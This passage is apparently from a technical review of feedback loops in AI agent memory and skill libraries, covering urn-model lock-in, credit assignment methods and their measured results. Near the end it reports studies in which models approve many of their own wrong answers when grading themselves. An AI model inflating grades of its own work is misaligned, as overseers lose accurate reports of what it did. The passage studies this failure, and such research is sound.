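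The first few draws have the most influence on the final shares. The first retrieval raises a routine's share from 50% to 67%, while a retrieval when the urn holds 100 balls changes it by less than one percentage point. Whichever routine the agent retrieves first has a 75% chance of finishing with the larger share. Someone who looked at the library later would see a stable preference for one routine and might reasonably assume that it worked better.

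If the agent adds a ball only after a success, the better routine is eventually retrieved more often, but this can take a long time. Suppose an established routine succeeds 60% of the time and a new one succeeds 90% of the time. Ignoring chance variation, if the new routine starts with one ball against nine, it has as many balls as the established one after about 2,000 retrievals. If it starts with one against 99, it needs about 2.7 million retrievals, more than an office agent cleaning spreadsheets will ever make with the same library.

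So far the chance of retrieval has been proportional to past use. Suppose instead that it is proportional to the square of past use. After one retrieval the counts are 2 and 1, and the leader's chance of being picked next is 4/5 instead of 2/3. If the leader is picked again, its chance rises to 9/10. After the first retrieval, there is a 54% chance that the agent never retrieves the other routine, and the agent is certain to eventually stop retrieving one of the two permanently.

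The mathematician Herman Rubin found a way to see why. Each of the two routines has its own clock, which rings when the routine is retrieved. The wait for the next ring is random and averages 1/W(x), where x is the routine's current number of balls and W(x) is the weight they carry. The order in which the clocks ring has the same probabilities as the draws from the urn. If the weight is x, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, so both clocks ring forever. If the weight is x², the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. Each routine would then collect infinitely many retrievals in a finite time, and once one has done so, the other is never drawn from the urn again. *Generic Behaviour of Strongly Reinforced Polya Urns* (2016) connects reinforced processes of this general kind to increasing returns in economics, where a product's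 lead helps it gain more customers.

With an ordinary retrieval score, whether one routine takes over can depend on how randomly the agent picks. Suppose it picks each routine with a probability proportional to e^(A/T), where A is the routine's score and the "temperature" T sets the amount of randomness. If the score includes the term ln(n + 1), where n is the number of past uses, that term becomes a factor of (n + 1)^(1/T). At T = 1 this is close to Pólya's urn, in which the chance of being picked is proportional to past use. At T = 0.5 the chance grows roughly with the square of past use, and one routine takes over. At temperatures above 1, the shares of two equally good routines drift back towards equality. Many libraries simply take the highest scores, so between two otherwise equal routines, the one used slightly more wins every time.

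This applies to routines that could replace each other. If retrieval weights similarity heavily enough, `fix-dates` can't take over the work of `repair-totals` through early luck alone, because the two suit different requests. Lock-in is a bigger risk when a library holds several routines for the same job, which tends to happen when an agent saves a new one after every success.

### How concentrated memory use becomes

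In *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) measured how unevenly agents draw on their memories. One experiment used a random walk through an artificial network of states. They compared several retrieval rules using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item is used equally and approaches 1 when one item gets all the use.

On a "scale-free" network, where a few states have many connections and most have few, the coefficient was 0.350 without retrieval, 0.595 with retrieval that ignored past use, and 0.633 with retrieval based on frequency of use. Most of the increase therefore came from retrieving a limited number of items at all, and only 0.038 came from favouring frequently used ones. Favouring them had a clearer effect on the most-used item, which was used 17 times as much as the median item when retrieval ignored frequency and 38 times as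 much when it didn't. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences could be noise.

It is also not entirely clear what Song and Cai counted. They define their basic measure as visits to each state, but describe the results as memory access. What a truly random walker retrieves doesn't affect where it goes, so either they counted something other than visits in the retrieval comparison, or retrieval influenced the walk in some way their definition leaves out.

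When a language model chose the moves, the most-used tenth of memories received 43.8% of all access, compared with 47.7% for the random walk. The model's choices produced a differently shaped distribution, but access was no more concentrated by this measure.

The experiment studied states rather than skills, and some states are busy because of where they sit in the network. Similarly, some skills are used more because more tasks need them. `fix-dates` should get far more use than `repair-totals`, because far more files need it. To show that past use caused a skewed library, researchers would have to run the same tasks with a retrieval rule that ignores past use and compare the results, as Song and Cai did for states.

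Concentration can also be useful. In a separate test, Song and Cai gave more of a fixed prompt budget to the highest-ranked memories. The agent wrongly predicted the next state 21.4% of the time, compared with 23.6% when every memory got an equal share and 26.7% when they reversed the ranking. The observed pattern of use was evidently somewhat informative about what the agent would need.

### Competition as the library grows

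Both routines start out equal in the urn, but in a real library some routines have an advantage before they are ever used. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026) studied this with skills in Anthropic's format, where the model picks from a list of descriptions and nothing depends on past use.

One study tested each skill alone and kept only the task-model pairs in which every skill supplied for the task raised the pass rate by at least four percentage points. This left 38 pairs, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study then placed the helpful skills in libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills and recorded which skills the agents loaded.

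| Skills in the library | Loaded only helpful skills | Loaded at least one other skill | Loaded nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the helpful ones | 88.0% | 0% | 12.0% |
| 52 | 80.3% | 3.7% | 16.1% |
| 102 | 64.4% | 7.3% | 28.3% |
| 202 | 52.6% | 8.9% | 38.5% |

With 202 skills, the pass rate fell by 21 points. To find out why, Song and Wei wrote the pass rate as a sum over the three kinds of run in the table, multiplying how often each kind happened by how often it succeeded. A larger library can lower the pass rate by changing how often each kind happens, which they call *skill shadowing*, or by lengthening the prompt, which can make an agent do worse even when it loads the right skill. Shadowing accounted for 14 of the 21 points, with a 95% interval of 6 to 26, and the other 7 could be noise.

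In one task, the agent had to count coins in a Mario video. A skill called `video-frame-extraction` sounded closer to the request than the skills that helped, and the agent loaded it in all 26 runs. But most of the displaced runs loaded no skill, mainly because Haiku went without one in 66% of runs with the largest library. Sonnet did so in fewer than 5%, and when it went wrong it usually loaded an unhelpful skill. Sonnet's shadowing effect was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

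The paper's list of common mix-ups with 202 skills adds up to 109 runs that began with a wrong skill, more than twice as many as its table allows. Still, other experiments also found that agents overlook skills more often than they confuse them. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of up to 30 skills and found that most of the drop in performance came as libraries grew from one skill to ten, mainly because models stopped loading any. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found the same pattern and largely reversed it by hiding only the irrelevant descriptions.

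The library size at which agents start choosing skills less accurately varies a lot. In *Single-Agent-Skills* (Li, 2026), cited in the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills*, agents chose correctly about 96% to 98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. In *SkillCoach* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro began to choose noticeably worse with about 45 irrelevant skills in the library, and GPT-5.5 with about 55.

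Shadowing affects the loop because a skill can't build up a record if the agent never loads it. If the library also ranks skills by past use, a skill with a broad, appealing description would tend to be loaded more often at first, and its higher count would then keep it ahead even after someone improved the other descriptions.

Choosing a small set of skills in advance, the usual remedy for an overcrowded prompt, could make this cycle worse. *Lost in Implicit Routing* found that doing so made agents load skills more reliably, although the set sometimes left out a skill that they needed later. Choosing the set requires some kind of score, and if that score includes past use, the skills that agents overlooked before are the most likely to be left out.

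### Competency traps and hot stoves

In 1988 Barbara Levitt and James March described a similar loop in organisations, the *competency trap*. An organisation gets good results from an inferior procedure, gains more experience with it, and so never practises a better one enough to make switching worthwhile.

In a competency trap, using a routine improves it, whereas the routines in the urn model stay equally good throughout. Suppose the agent has revised `fix-dates` many times and it now works on 90% of files. A new routine built on a better date library works on 80%, and would reach 98% after a few rounds of fixes. An agent that always picks the routine with the best current results will stay with `fix-dates`, and every individual choice will be correct. Measuring current performance more accurately wouldn't help, because the agent would have to accept some worse results now to find out how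 good the new routine could become.

A saved file doesn't improve through use alone, and the agent can't get better at following it with practice, as an employee would, because the model's weights stay fixed. This kind of trap therefore needs an agent that revises the routines it uses.

The *hot stove effect*, which Jerker Denrell and March described in 2001, occurs when bad experiences lead someone to avoid an option, so they stop collecting the evidence that could correct a mistaken impression. More trials correct the reputation of an option that looks better than it is, but an option that looks worse than it is gets no more trials, so its reputation stays too low. This can happen even if practice brings no improvement. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

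The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. An agent has a dependable routine that works half the time, and it tries a new one that works 70% of the time. It abandons the new one for good as soon as failures outnumber successes. Let x be the chance that the balance of successes over failures ever drops by one. It drops immediately with a probability of 0.3. Otherwise it rises by one and must then drop twice, so

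x = 0.3 + 0.7x².

The applicable solution is x = 3/7, or about 43%. An agent with this rule therefore discards the better routine almost half the time, and the routine's record will show more failures than successes. If every new routine started with two imaginary successes, its balance would have to fall by three before the agent discarded it, and the chance of that would drop to (3/7)³, or about 8%.

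### When failures correct the loop

Simsek ran a simulation in which the loop caused no such damage. The simulation had 100 memories with fixed, known levels of usefulness, spread evenly between 0 and 1. In each of 10,000 episodes, the agent retrieved eight memories, and its chance of success was roughly their average usefulness. Each memory's score was the share of its retrievals that ended in success, and memories with higher scores were more likely to be retrieved again.

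Simsek tested this with random retrieval forced at least 10% of the time, at least 5% of the time, and with no minimum. After 10,000 episodes, the rank correlation between scores and true usefulness was between 0.895 and 0.899 in all three versions, slightly above the 0.890 for purely random retrieval. Simsek argues that the loop corrects itself, because a memory that scores too high is retrieved more often, is involved in more failures and loses its advantage.

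In the urn, every retrieval raises a routine's weight, but Simsek's score is a proportion, so an extra retrieval raises it only if the result is better than the memory's average so far. If a library counts successes without subtracting failures, a routine that often fails can still build up a high score by being retrieved often.

The simulation was also a mild test, because even the version without forced exploration explored a great deal. A memory of usefulness U appears with seven others that average about 0.5, so its score settles near (U + 3.5)/8, which is about 0.44 for the worst possible memory and 0.56 for the best. Simsek gives the temperature as 3 but doesn't write out the formula. If the scores are divided by the temperature, as is usual, the agent favours the best memory over the worst by only about 4% once the scores have settled. If they are multiplied by it, the difference is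 about 45%. In both cases every memory comes up hundreds of times.

An agent that always retrieved the eight highest-scoring memories would be a much harder test, because a memory with a few early failures might never be retrieved again. Simsek says the result covers one temperature and a stable set of tasks. The untested cases Simsek lists include memories whose usefulness changes over time and specialist memories that are rarely useful, and `repair-totals` is one such specialist.

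### Paying the agent to explore

Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, built the opposite of Simsek's score, an importance rating that can rise but never fall, and added a bonus for neglected memories to compensate. Their system answers questions about long conversations. After each answer, it measures how much of each retrieved memory's wording appears in the answer (τ) and updates the memory's importance w:

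w ← min(1, w + 0.3·τ/(rank + 1)).

The increase shrinks with rank, so a memory in first place gains three times as much as one in fifth place for the same overlap. For the next question, the system multiplies each memory's similarity by roughly 1 + w, so a memory with full importance counts about double. Multiplying limits the loop in one way, because a memory with no similarity to the question gains nothing from earlier retrievals.

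Anand and colleagues did not let importance fall because, when they made it fade with age, the system found 5.9 percentage points less of the evidence for questions that combine several facts. A fact can go unmentioned for many sessions and then turn out to be essential.

To stop early favourites from crowding out everything else, they add a bonus to each memory's score:

b = 0.05·√(ln(1 + t)/(1 + n)),

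where t is the number of questions so far and n is the number of times the system has retrieved this memory. The formula belongs to a family of "upper confidence bound" methods, which favour options that have had few trials because their true value is still uncertain.

With these settings the bonus is small. The test conversations had about 190 questions each. By the last one, a memory that the system had never retrieved would get a bonus of 0.115, and one retrieved 20 times would get 0.025, a difference of 0.09. For a memory with a similarity of 0.6, an importance of only 0.2 adds 0.12 to the score. The bonus can therefore change the order of memories whose scores are close, but it can't make up for even a moderate gap.

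Anand and colleagues tested the system on 1,905 questions. Without feedback from past answers, the top five results contained 58.8% of the relevant evidence.

| Version | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, no bonus | 0.42 | −0.12 to 0.96 |
| Feedback and bonus | 1.13 | 0.21 to 2.05 |
| The same, learning only from confident answers | 1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 |

Feedback had a small effect with the bonus and no clear effect without it. This fits the idea that exploration prevents lock-in, but Anand and colleagues did not test whether the 0.71-point difference between the two versions could be due to chance. They also did not test the bonus without feedback, so it might have helped for a reason unrelated to lock-in. And they measured only whether the system found the evidence, not whether retrieval became less concentrated.

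Exploration is also less risky here than it would be for many agents. An irrelevant memory only takes up one of five places in a prompt, whereas an untested routine for editing spreadsheets could damage a file.

A count-based bonus can also work against specialist routines. MEMOIR raises n after every retrieval, whether or not the memory helped, which keeps it from trying the same useless memory repeatedly. If the office agent followed this rule, the bonus might bring up `repair-totals` in January for a file whose totals were correct. That retrieval would not test whether the routine works, but it would still shrink the bonus, so `repair-totals` would have a lower score when a broken quarterly report arrived in March.

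## Which stored routine gets the credit for a success

An agent often puts several routines in the prompt and gets back one result. The record of the March sales file, for example, doesn't show whether `fix-dates` or `tidy-sheet` helped. Dividing credit for one result among its possible causes is called the credit assignment problem. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the usual methods pass credit back through a sequence of actions. Simsek points out that these methods don't apply directly to a library, because the agent retrieves its memories all at once rather than in sequence.

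### Memory Worth

Simsek's solution is Memory Worth, the score from the feedback-loop experiment. It needs only two counters per memory, one for successes and one for failures:

MW = successes / (successes + failures).

A memory the agent has never retrieved scores 0.5. The full version weights each retrieval by the memory's presumed influence, but in Simsek's main experiment the choice of weights made almost no difference. Keeping both counters is useful because a memory with 8 successes out of 10 scores the same as one with 80 out of 100 but has a tenth of the evidence.

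Simsek proves that the score converges to the agent's chance of success on tasks where it retrieves the memory. The proof mainly assumes that this chance stays constant and that the agent never stops retrieving the memory. The observed share of successes then approaches the true chance, as the share of heads does when someone keeps tossing a coin.

The theorem also assumes that, given the history so far, whether the agent retrieves a memory is independent of whether the task succeeds. The proof doesn't need this assumption, which, taken literally, would make the score useless, since every memory would have the same chance of success. Simsek says the main experiment meets the assumption because retrieval is random, but success in that experiment depends on which memories the agent draws.

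Simsek states that Memory Worth measures association, not causation. A memory can score well because it helps, because it comes up on easy tasks, or because it appears alongside better memories.

The main experiment drew memories at random, which ruled out the last two explanations. The rank correlation between the scores and true usefulness eventually reached the 0.89 mentioned earlier, but it was only 0.66 after 2,000 tasks, when the agent had retrieved each memory about 160 times.

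Learning is slow because one memory out of eight has little effect on the result. The true scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.036. After 160 retrievals, chance alone moves a score by about 0.040, which is more than that spread. After 800 retrievals, the number each memory had by the end, the noise falls to about 0.018. The office agent needs `repair-totals` about ten times a year, so that routine would take 16 years to reach 160 retrievals.

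### Good routines on hard tasks

Simsek's second experiment used 70 generalist memories of varying usefulness and 30 specialists, all with a high usefulness of 0.85. Easy tasks, with a base success rate of 78%, drew only on generalists, while hard tasks, with a base rate of 28%, drew on both. Because the specialists were used only on hard tasks, they collected many failures, and the correlation between score and usefulness fell to about −0.33. An agent that chose memories by these scores would tend to choose the less useful ones.

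More data would not have helped, because the scores were correctly converging to the chance of success when the agent retrieves the memory. For a specialist memory, that chance mostly reflected how difficult its tasks were.

When Simsek counted only the hard tasks, the correlation rose to 0.14, still far below 0.89. Simsek attributes the remaining gap to the low success rate on hard tasks, but a base rate that all the memories share can't change their order. The gap seems more likely to come from having fewer results to learn from, or from individual memories having little influence on those results. The correction relied on knowing which tasks were hard, and a real agent would have to work that out, for example by grouping similar requests.

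The office agent could easily have the same problem. Suppose `repair-totals` fixes 70% of the reports with broken totals, and the agent fixes none of them without it. `tidy-sheet` goes into the prompt for ordinary files. Users accept 95% of those files with it and 90% without it. Memory Worth is 0.70 for `repair-totals` and 0.95 for `tidy-sheet`, although their causal contributions are 0.70 and 0.05.

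### Hitchhikers

Another of Simsek's experiments paired an "anchor" memory of usefulness 0.90 with a hitchhiker of usefulness 0.05. When the agent always retrieved them together, both ended with a score of about 0.49. When it retrieved the anchor alone in 10% of episodes, the scores were 0.496 and 0.490. A meaningful gap began to appear only at about 30%, a threshold that Simsek warns is specific to the simulation.

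Even then the gap is small, and it comes entirely from the anchor. The hitchhiker never appears without its partner, so its own score stays at about 0.49 however often the agent retrieves the anchor alone. The anchor's score rises towards 0.55, its expected value with seven average companions, so at 30% the two should differ by only about 0.017. To lower the hitchhiker's score, the agent would have to retrieve it without the anchor. (Simsek reports a score of 0 for the hitchhiker when the two never appear together, but by the definition a memory that the agent never retrieves should score 0.5.)

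Simsek also tested Memory Worth on real text, using a library of 20 sentences that a program ranked by a mix of similarity and Memory Worth. No agent was involved, and a task counted as a success if the retrieved sentences contained the right keywords. One sentence gave a fact about Czechoslovakia that was correct for the first 100 tasks and wrong afterwards. Its score fell from about 0.97 to 0.17 over 3,000 tasks, which shows that Memory Worth can detect a memory that has gone out of date. It did not detect an unhelpful sentence that was retrieved alongside a helpful one. A general sentence about Python list methods, which did not help with reversing a list, ended at 0.77, the same as the sentence that did help, because the two were close in meaning and were repeatedly retrieved together.

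The name comes from genetics. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to offspring together, so when a useful one spreads, its neighbour spreads too, even if the neighbour has no effect or is slightly harmful. John Maynard Smith and John Haigh worked out the mathematics of this in 1974. Over the generations, recombination (the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes) tends to separate the two variants, and whether the neighbour keeps spreading then depends on its own effects.

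A library has no equivalent of genetic recombination unless a designer adds one, so two routines whose descriptions suit the same requests will keep appearing together. `tidy-sheet` also remains a single file and gains only a higher score, whereas a genetic hitchhiker gains copies. A designer can separate two routines at any time by leaving one out of the prompt.

### Leaving routines out at random

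To see what leaving a routine out adds, let *a* be the agent's success rate on tasks where it uses the routine, *b* the rate it would have had on those same tasks without the routine, and *c* its success rate on all other tasks. Then

a − c = (a − b) + (b − c).

The first part, *a* − *b*, is the routine's causal contribution. The second, *b* − *c*, is how much easier or harder the routine's tasks are than the other tasks. An ordinary log contains *a* and *c*, but not *b*. For `repair-totals`, *a* is 0.70 and *b* is 0. If the agent succeeds on 92% of other files, *a* − *c* is −0.22, and the routine looks harmful because its tasks are hard. Memory Worth is *a* alone.

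The agent can estimate *b* by tossing a coin each time retrieval selects the routine and leaving the routine out on tails. The tasks with and without the routine are then alike on average, so the success rate without it estimates *b*. If the agent tosses a separate coin for each routine, this method also distinguishes hitchhikers from useful companions.

*MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) applied this idea to agents that manage investments, where the market affects results as task difficulty does elsewhere. When prices rise, most portfolios do well, and whatever lessons were in the agent's prompt get credit for the gains. Across four test settings, the average result of decisions that used a lesson had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the return of an evenly spread portfolio, but only −0.03 to 0.11 with what the lesson itself contributed.

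For each decision, MemTrial retrieves four lessons and writes eight drafts: one with no lessons, one with all four, and one with each of the six possible pairs. Each lesson appears in half of the drafts, and its contribution is the average result of those drafts minus the average of the others. All eight drafts face the same market, so any effect common to all of them cancels out. The method assumes that the agent's trades don't move prices, so it can calculate what each draft would have earned without carrying it out. It's harder to calculate the results of untried drafts for an agent that sends emails or edits a live database.

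Wu and colleagues tested which kind of credit identifies good lessons by planting twelve lessons of known quality: three useful, six neutral and three misleading. After ten simulated years of monthly decisions, with lessons of moderate influence, credit based on results correlated at 0.08 with the lessons' true quality, compared with 0.81 for MemTrial's values.

On real markets, the values assigned to lessons were rarely reliable. On one benchmark, the lessons made a detectable difference on about 85% of days, but their past contributions did not predict later ones, and the system relied on its values for only 0.3% of decisions. A lesson can therefore affect the result nearly every day without being consistently helpful or harmful. The method also requires eight times as many model calls as writing a single draft.

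### How many tasks a test needs

Statistics gives a rough formula for the number of tasks needed in each group, with the routine and without it:

n ≈ 7.85 · [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)².

The terms in the square brackets measure how much individual results vary, and the factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the contribution roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

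For `tidy-sheet`, with success rates of 95% and 90%, the formula gives about 430 files in each group. At a hundred files a month, the test would take nearly nine months even if retrieval selected the routine every time.

`repair-totals` has a much larger effect, so by an exact calculation the test needs only eight reports with it and eight without it. But the agent sees about ten such reports a year, so the test would still take more than a year and a half, and the eight reports done without the routine would go out with the wrong totals. A rare routine with a more ordinary effect, such as raising success from 50% to 70%, would need about 90 reports in each group, which would take 18 years. The least-used routines are therefore the hardest to justify with evidence from live work, even when they matter a lot.

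An agent can avoid the wait by saving old files and running each one with and without the routine. This also makes the comparison more precise, because differences between files don't affect it.

Many comparisons of runs with and without a stored routine will show no difference. *MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restarted an agent from the same point in a task with and without a single memory. Of 1,041 comparisons on ALFWorld's simulated household chores, 86.9% showed no measurable change in behaviour. A memory's similarity to the current situation had almost no correlation with its usefulness (−0.011), which is a problem for any library that treats similarity as a sign of value. These memories came from earlier in the same task, so the figures may differ for routines carried over from other tasks.

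Guo and colleagues used the comparisons to train a small program that predicts a memory's contribution, so the agent doesn't need to run a test at every step. With memories limited to 500 tokens (small chunks of text), the agent completed 86.6% of tasks, compared with 65.7% when it chose memories by matching keywords.

### Duplicates and dependencies

Removing one routine at a time to measure its contribution gives the wrong answer when two routines do the same job. If a library holds two equally good functions for converting dates, removing either one changes nothing, because the agent uses the other. Both therefore appear useless, but an agent that deleted both could no longer convert dates.

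The solution is to test each routine alongside different sets of other routines. Suppose the agent succeeds whenever it has at least one of the two date functions and fails otherwise. Adding the first function raises the success rate from 0 to 1 if the second is absent and doesn't change it if the second is present. If the two cases are equally common, the average increase is 0.5, and the two functions share the credit. MemTrial's drafts estimate this average, which is called the Banzhaf value after a measure of voting power. The Shapley value, a related measure, averages over the orders in which one could add the routines, and it is also 0.5 here.

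Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of routines. Four routines have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024. *SkillShapley* (2026) uses Shapley values for the separate instructions within a skill file, and approximates them because testing each combination means running the agent on real tasks.

Dependencies cause the opposite error. In Voyager's library, `craftWoodenPlanks` calls `mineWoodLog`, so removing only `mineWoodLog` leaves a program that crashes when there is no log. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) points out that removing one part of a skill when other parts depend on it measures breakage instead of contribution, so its method tests only combinations in which every part has what it depends on. By the same reasoning, a test of `mineWoodLog` should compare the working pair with neither function, or with a version of `craftWoodenPlanks` that gets its logs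 another way.

### Testing a hundred skills at once

*Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whole libraries with a system called ASSAY. For GPT-5.1, the library contained 103 skills that a model had written from experience. ASSAY made 12 random selections from it, giving each skill a 40% chance of inclusion, and ran 15 practice tasks with each selection. A skill's score on a task is the success rate with the selections that include it minus the rate with those that don't. This method needs far fewer runs than testing the skills one by one, because each of the 180 runs provides evidence about every skill.

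The individual scores are very noisy. A typical skill is in about five selections and missing from seven, so the standard deviation of its score on one task can be as high as

√[¼ · (1/5 + 1/7)] ≈ 0.29.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues calculate that 12 selections give a 38.5% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30. Thirty selections would raise this chance to 80% but would require 450 runs.

With only 12 selections, the test also creates new hitchhikers by chance. Two skills have a 52% chance of being both in or both out of any one selection, and about a 0.04% chance of matching in all 12. A library of 103 skills has 5,253 pairs, so about two pairs should match in all 12 by chance. The two skills in such a pair get identical scores on every task, regardless of what each one does.

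Wang, Zhou and colleagues report that over 90% of the skills are "causally heterogeneous", meaning that a skill's effect differs by at least 0.40 between tasks. But they also find that, with 12 selections, noise alone would push nearly every skill past that threshold. One of their main examples, a rule about checking contacts before requesting a payment, scores from +0.50 on one kind of task to −0.67 on another, a range of 1.17. If the noise is near its maximum, 15 scores for a skill with no effect would typically span almost as much, about one point.

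For each new task, ASSAY finds the eight most similar practice tasks, averages each skill's scores on them, and leaves out the skills that seem harmful. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues reversed the rule and left out the skills with the best scores, performance dropped by 4.7 points. This is better evidence that the scores contain some real information, even though most of them are unreliable individually.

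The main test was AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and shopping. GPT-5.1 completed 52.5% of the harder tasks without skills, 49.9% with an uncurated library and 66.4% with ASSAY. All seven models tested improved on AppWorld, though two gained nothing on a customer-service benchmark.

Measurement accounts for only part of the gain. ASSAY also adds five hand-written templates that it never removes, and on the easier tasks these accounted for 6.0 of GPT-5.1's 15.5-point improvement. Leaving out skills for each task added 7.5 points, and reorganising the library added 2.0. The results for the harder tasks also contain an error. The overall figure of 66.4% should be an average across the three difficulty levels, but the lowest figure reported for any level is 68.7%.

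Fifteen practice tasks are also too few to cover rare needs. If none of them involved broken totals, `repair-totals` would show no benefit, however many selections the system tried.

### Asking the agent what helped

Rerunning tasks isn't always practical. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent explain its own result. After a task, the system reopens the agent's session and asks it to divide the work into subtasks, each with one goal and at most one linked skill. The agent then chooses one of 11 explanations for each subtask. For a success, it can say that it relied on a skill and also worked something out itself, that it looked at a skill but didn't use it, or that it saw no skill. For a failure, it can attribute the failure to the skill, itself or the environment. The agent also lists the lines of the skill file it relied on.

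This takes one extra conversation instead of many repeated runs, and it could catch simple hitchhikers. If the agent had read `tidy-sheet` but used only `fix-dates`, an accurate account would give `tidy-sheet` no credit. But an agent can also follow a skill line by line and succeed on a task it would have completed anyway, and the record of a single run doesn't show whether it needed the skill.

SkillsVote changes its library only when the agent solves a subtask and discovers something reusable. It then edits the linked skill or creates a new one. It skips failures, even those that the agent attributes to a skill. This prevents a misdiagnosed failure from damaging a good skill, but a faulty skill gets corrected only when an agent works around the fault and succeeds.

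Liu and colleagues tested SkillsVote with three models on two programming benchmarks, starting each time from an empty library. It raised the success rate by 0.9 to 2.7 points over the same agent without skills. They then tested a simpler version in which the agent turned finished runs into skills without first working out what had caused the result. SkillsVote tied with this version in one of the six comparisons and beat it by 0.3 to 5.2 points in the other five. This suggests that assigning credit helped, although the two versions also differ in their rules for editing skills. Neither comparison measures how often the agent identifies the right skill.

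### Comparing a revision with the old version

*EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem by limiting how many skills go into the prompt. The agent receives the same general skill for every task and at most one specialist skill, so at most two skills can get credit for a result. When a task fails, a stronger model compares the run with a successful one and decides whether to blame the wording of a skill, a missing instruction, the choice of specialist or the agent itself.

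That diagnosis only suggests a revision. To decide whether to accept it, EvoMoSkill runs the old and new libraries several times on the same tasks. A revised specialist skill must produce enough extra successes, and the gain must appear in enough of the repetitions. EvoMoSkill also rejects a revision if too many tasks go from being solved in every run to being solved in none.

Another check guards against an unlucky baseline. Suppose the old library has solved a task 80% of the time. In five new runs it happens to succeed twice, while the revised library succeeds four times. The revision gains two successes compared with those runs, but none compared with the old library's past rate, which would also give four successes in five runs on average. EvoMoSkill requires the gain to be large enough by both measures. Revisions that pass must then do well on a separate set of tasks.

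Feng and colleagues removed or weakened these checks one at a time, using three models on three benchmarks.

| Check removed or weakened | Average drop in points | Settings where the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs (one run instead) | 4.6 | 8 of 9 |
| Comparison with past results | 3.5 | 8 of 9 |
| Limit on tasks made worse | 6.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Test on separate tasks | 5.1 | 8 of 9 |

All the checks seem to help. The limit on how many tasks a revision can make worse helped most, perhaps because a revision can score well on average while breaking a few tasks that used to work. The complete system scored 14.9 to 23.8 points higher than the same models without skills, averaged over five benchmarks. It beat the best competing method for each model by 4.0 to 6.8 points.

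After accepting a specialist skill, EvoMoSkill keeps testing it on a fixed set of tasks and retires it if its success rate stays well below the rate at which it was admitted. This test compares current and past success rates, so it doesn't measure how much the skill contributes to success. A specialist could be retired because of a decline caused by a later change to the general skill. A specialist may also stop making any difference once the general skill includes the same advice, but stay in the library because its tasks keep succeeding.

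## What happens when the agent grades its own memories

The methods in the last section all require knowing whether a task succeeded. On a benchmark this is easy, because the researchers have the correct answers. The office agent has no correct copy of the March sales file to compare with its own, and neither does the user, which is why they needed the agent. Users often don't say whether a result was right, and some mistakes go unnoticed for months. The practical substitute is to have a language model, often the same one that did the work, judge each result, and to use its judgments to decide what the agent stores or trusts.

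### Agents copy what they retrieve

A wrong verdict does more damage in a library than in a single conversation, because agents tend to imitate the records they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call this *experience-following*. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. If the stored output was wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake, and storing the result gives the agent another wrong record to copy in later tasks, a process called *error propagation*.

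The study covered three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a few seconds of driving, and one identifies attacks from network traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 records in memory and worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks under one of four rules for adding new records. The first rule added nothing, and the second added everything. Under the third, loose rule, a language model decided whether a result was good enough to add. The fourth, strict rule compared the result with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer.

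| Admission rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Loose | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, though the difference for the network agent was only a quarter of a point. The loose rule had mixed effects. The health-records agent solved only about 750 tasks, but the rule added about 1,780 records to its library, so more than half of the additions must have been wrong. Its accuracy still nearly doubled compared with the fixed library. The driving agent did worse with loosely filtered records than with no new ones.

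To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved records but replaced the stored routes with correct ones. The ordinary agent fell further and further behind this error-free version under the loose rule and the rule that admitted everything, but caught up under the strict rule. This comparison is better evidence than the correlation between similar tasks and similar outputs. They calculated that correlation from running averages, which can rise together just because the library is growing.

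They also tried two deletion rules. One removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved in the last few hundred tasks. It shrank the libraries by 60% to 85% and changed success rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. The other waits until the agent has retrieved a record about five times, averages the grades of the resulting tasks, and deletes the record if the average is low. With the strict grader, this second rule raised success rates by 0.9 to 4.3 points. With the loose grader, it raised the health-records agent's rate by 0.7 points but lowered the driving agent's by 3.0 and the network agent's by 7.6. The loose grader let wrong records in and then also made mistakes in choosing which to delete. Using both rules together left the smallest libraries, so the agents presumably deleted records that failed either test, although the printed formula requires them to fail both.

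### The Echo Gap

In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. The researchers call this rate *leniency*. They warn against using the figures to rank the models, because they did not establish the correct answers the same way for each one.

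A grade's inflation is b = *r* − *U*, where *r* is the stored grade and *U* is the record's true value (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Asadolahi and colleagues call inflation the *Echo Gap* when it occurs on wrong records and is associated with more reuse of them. A high grade can increase a wrong record's influence.

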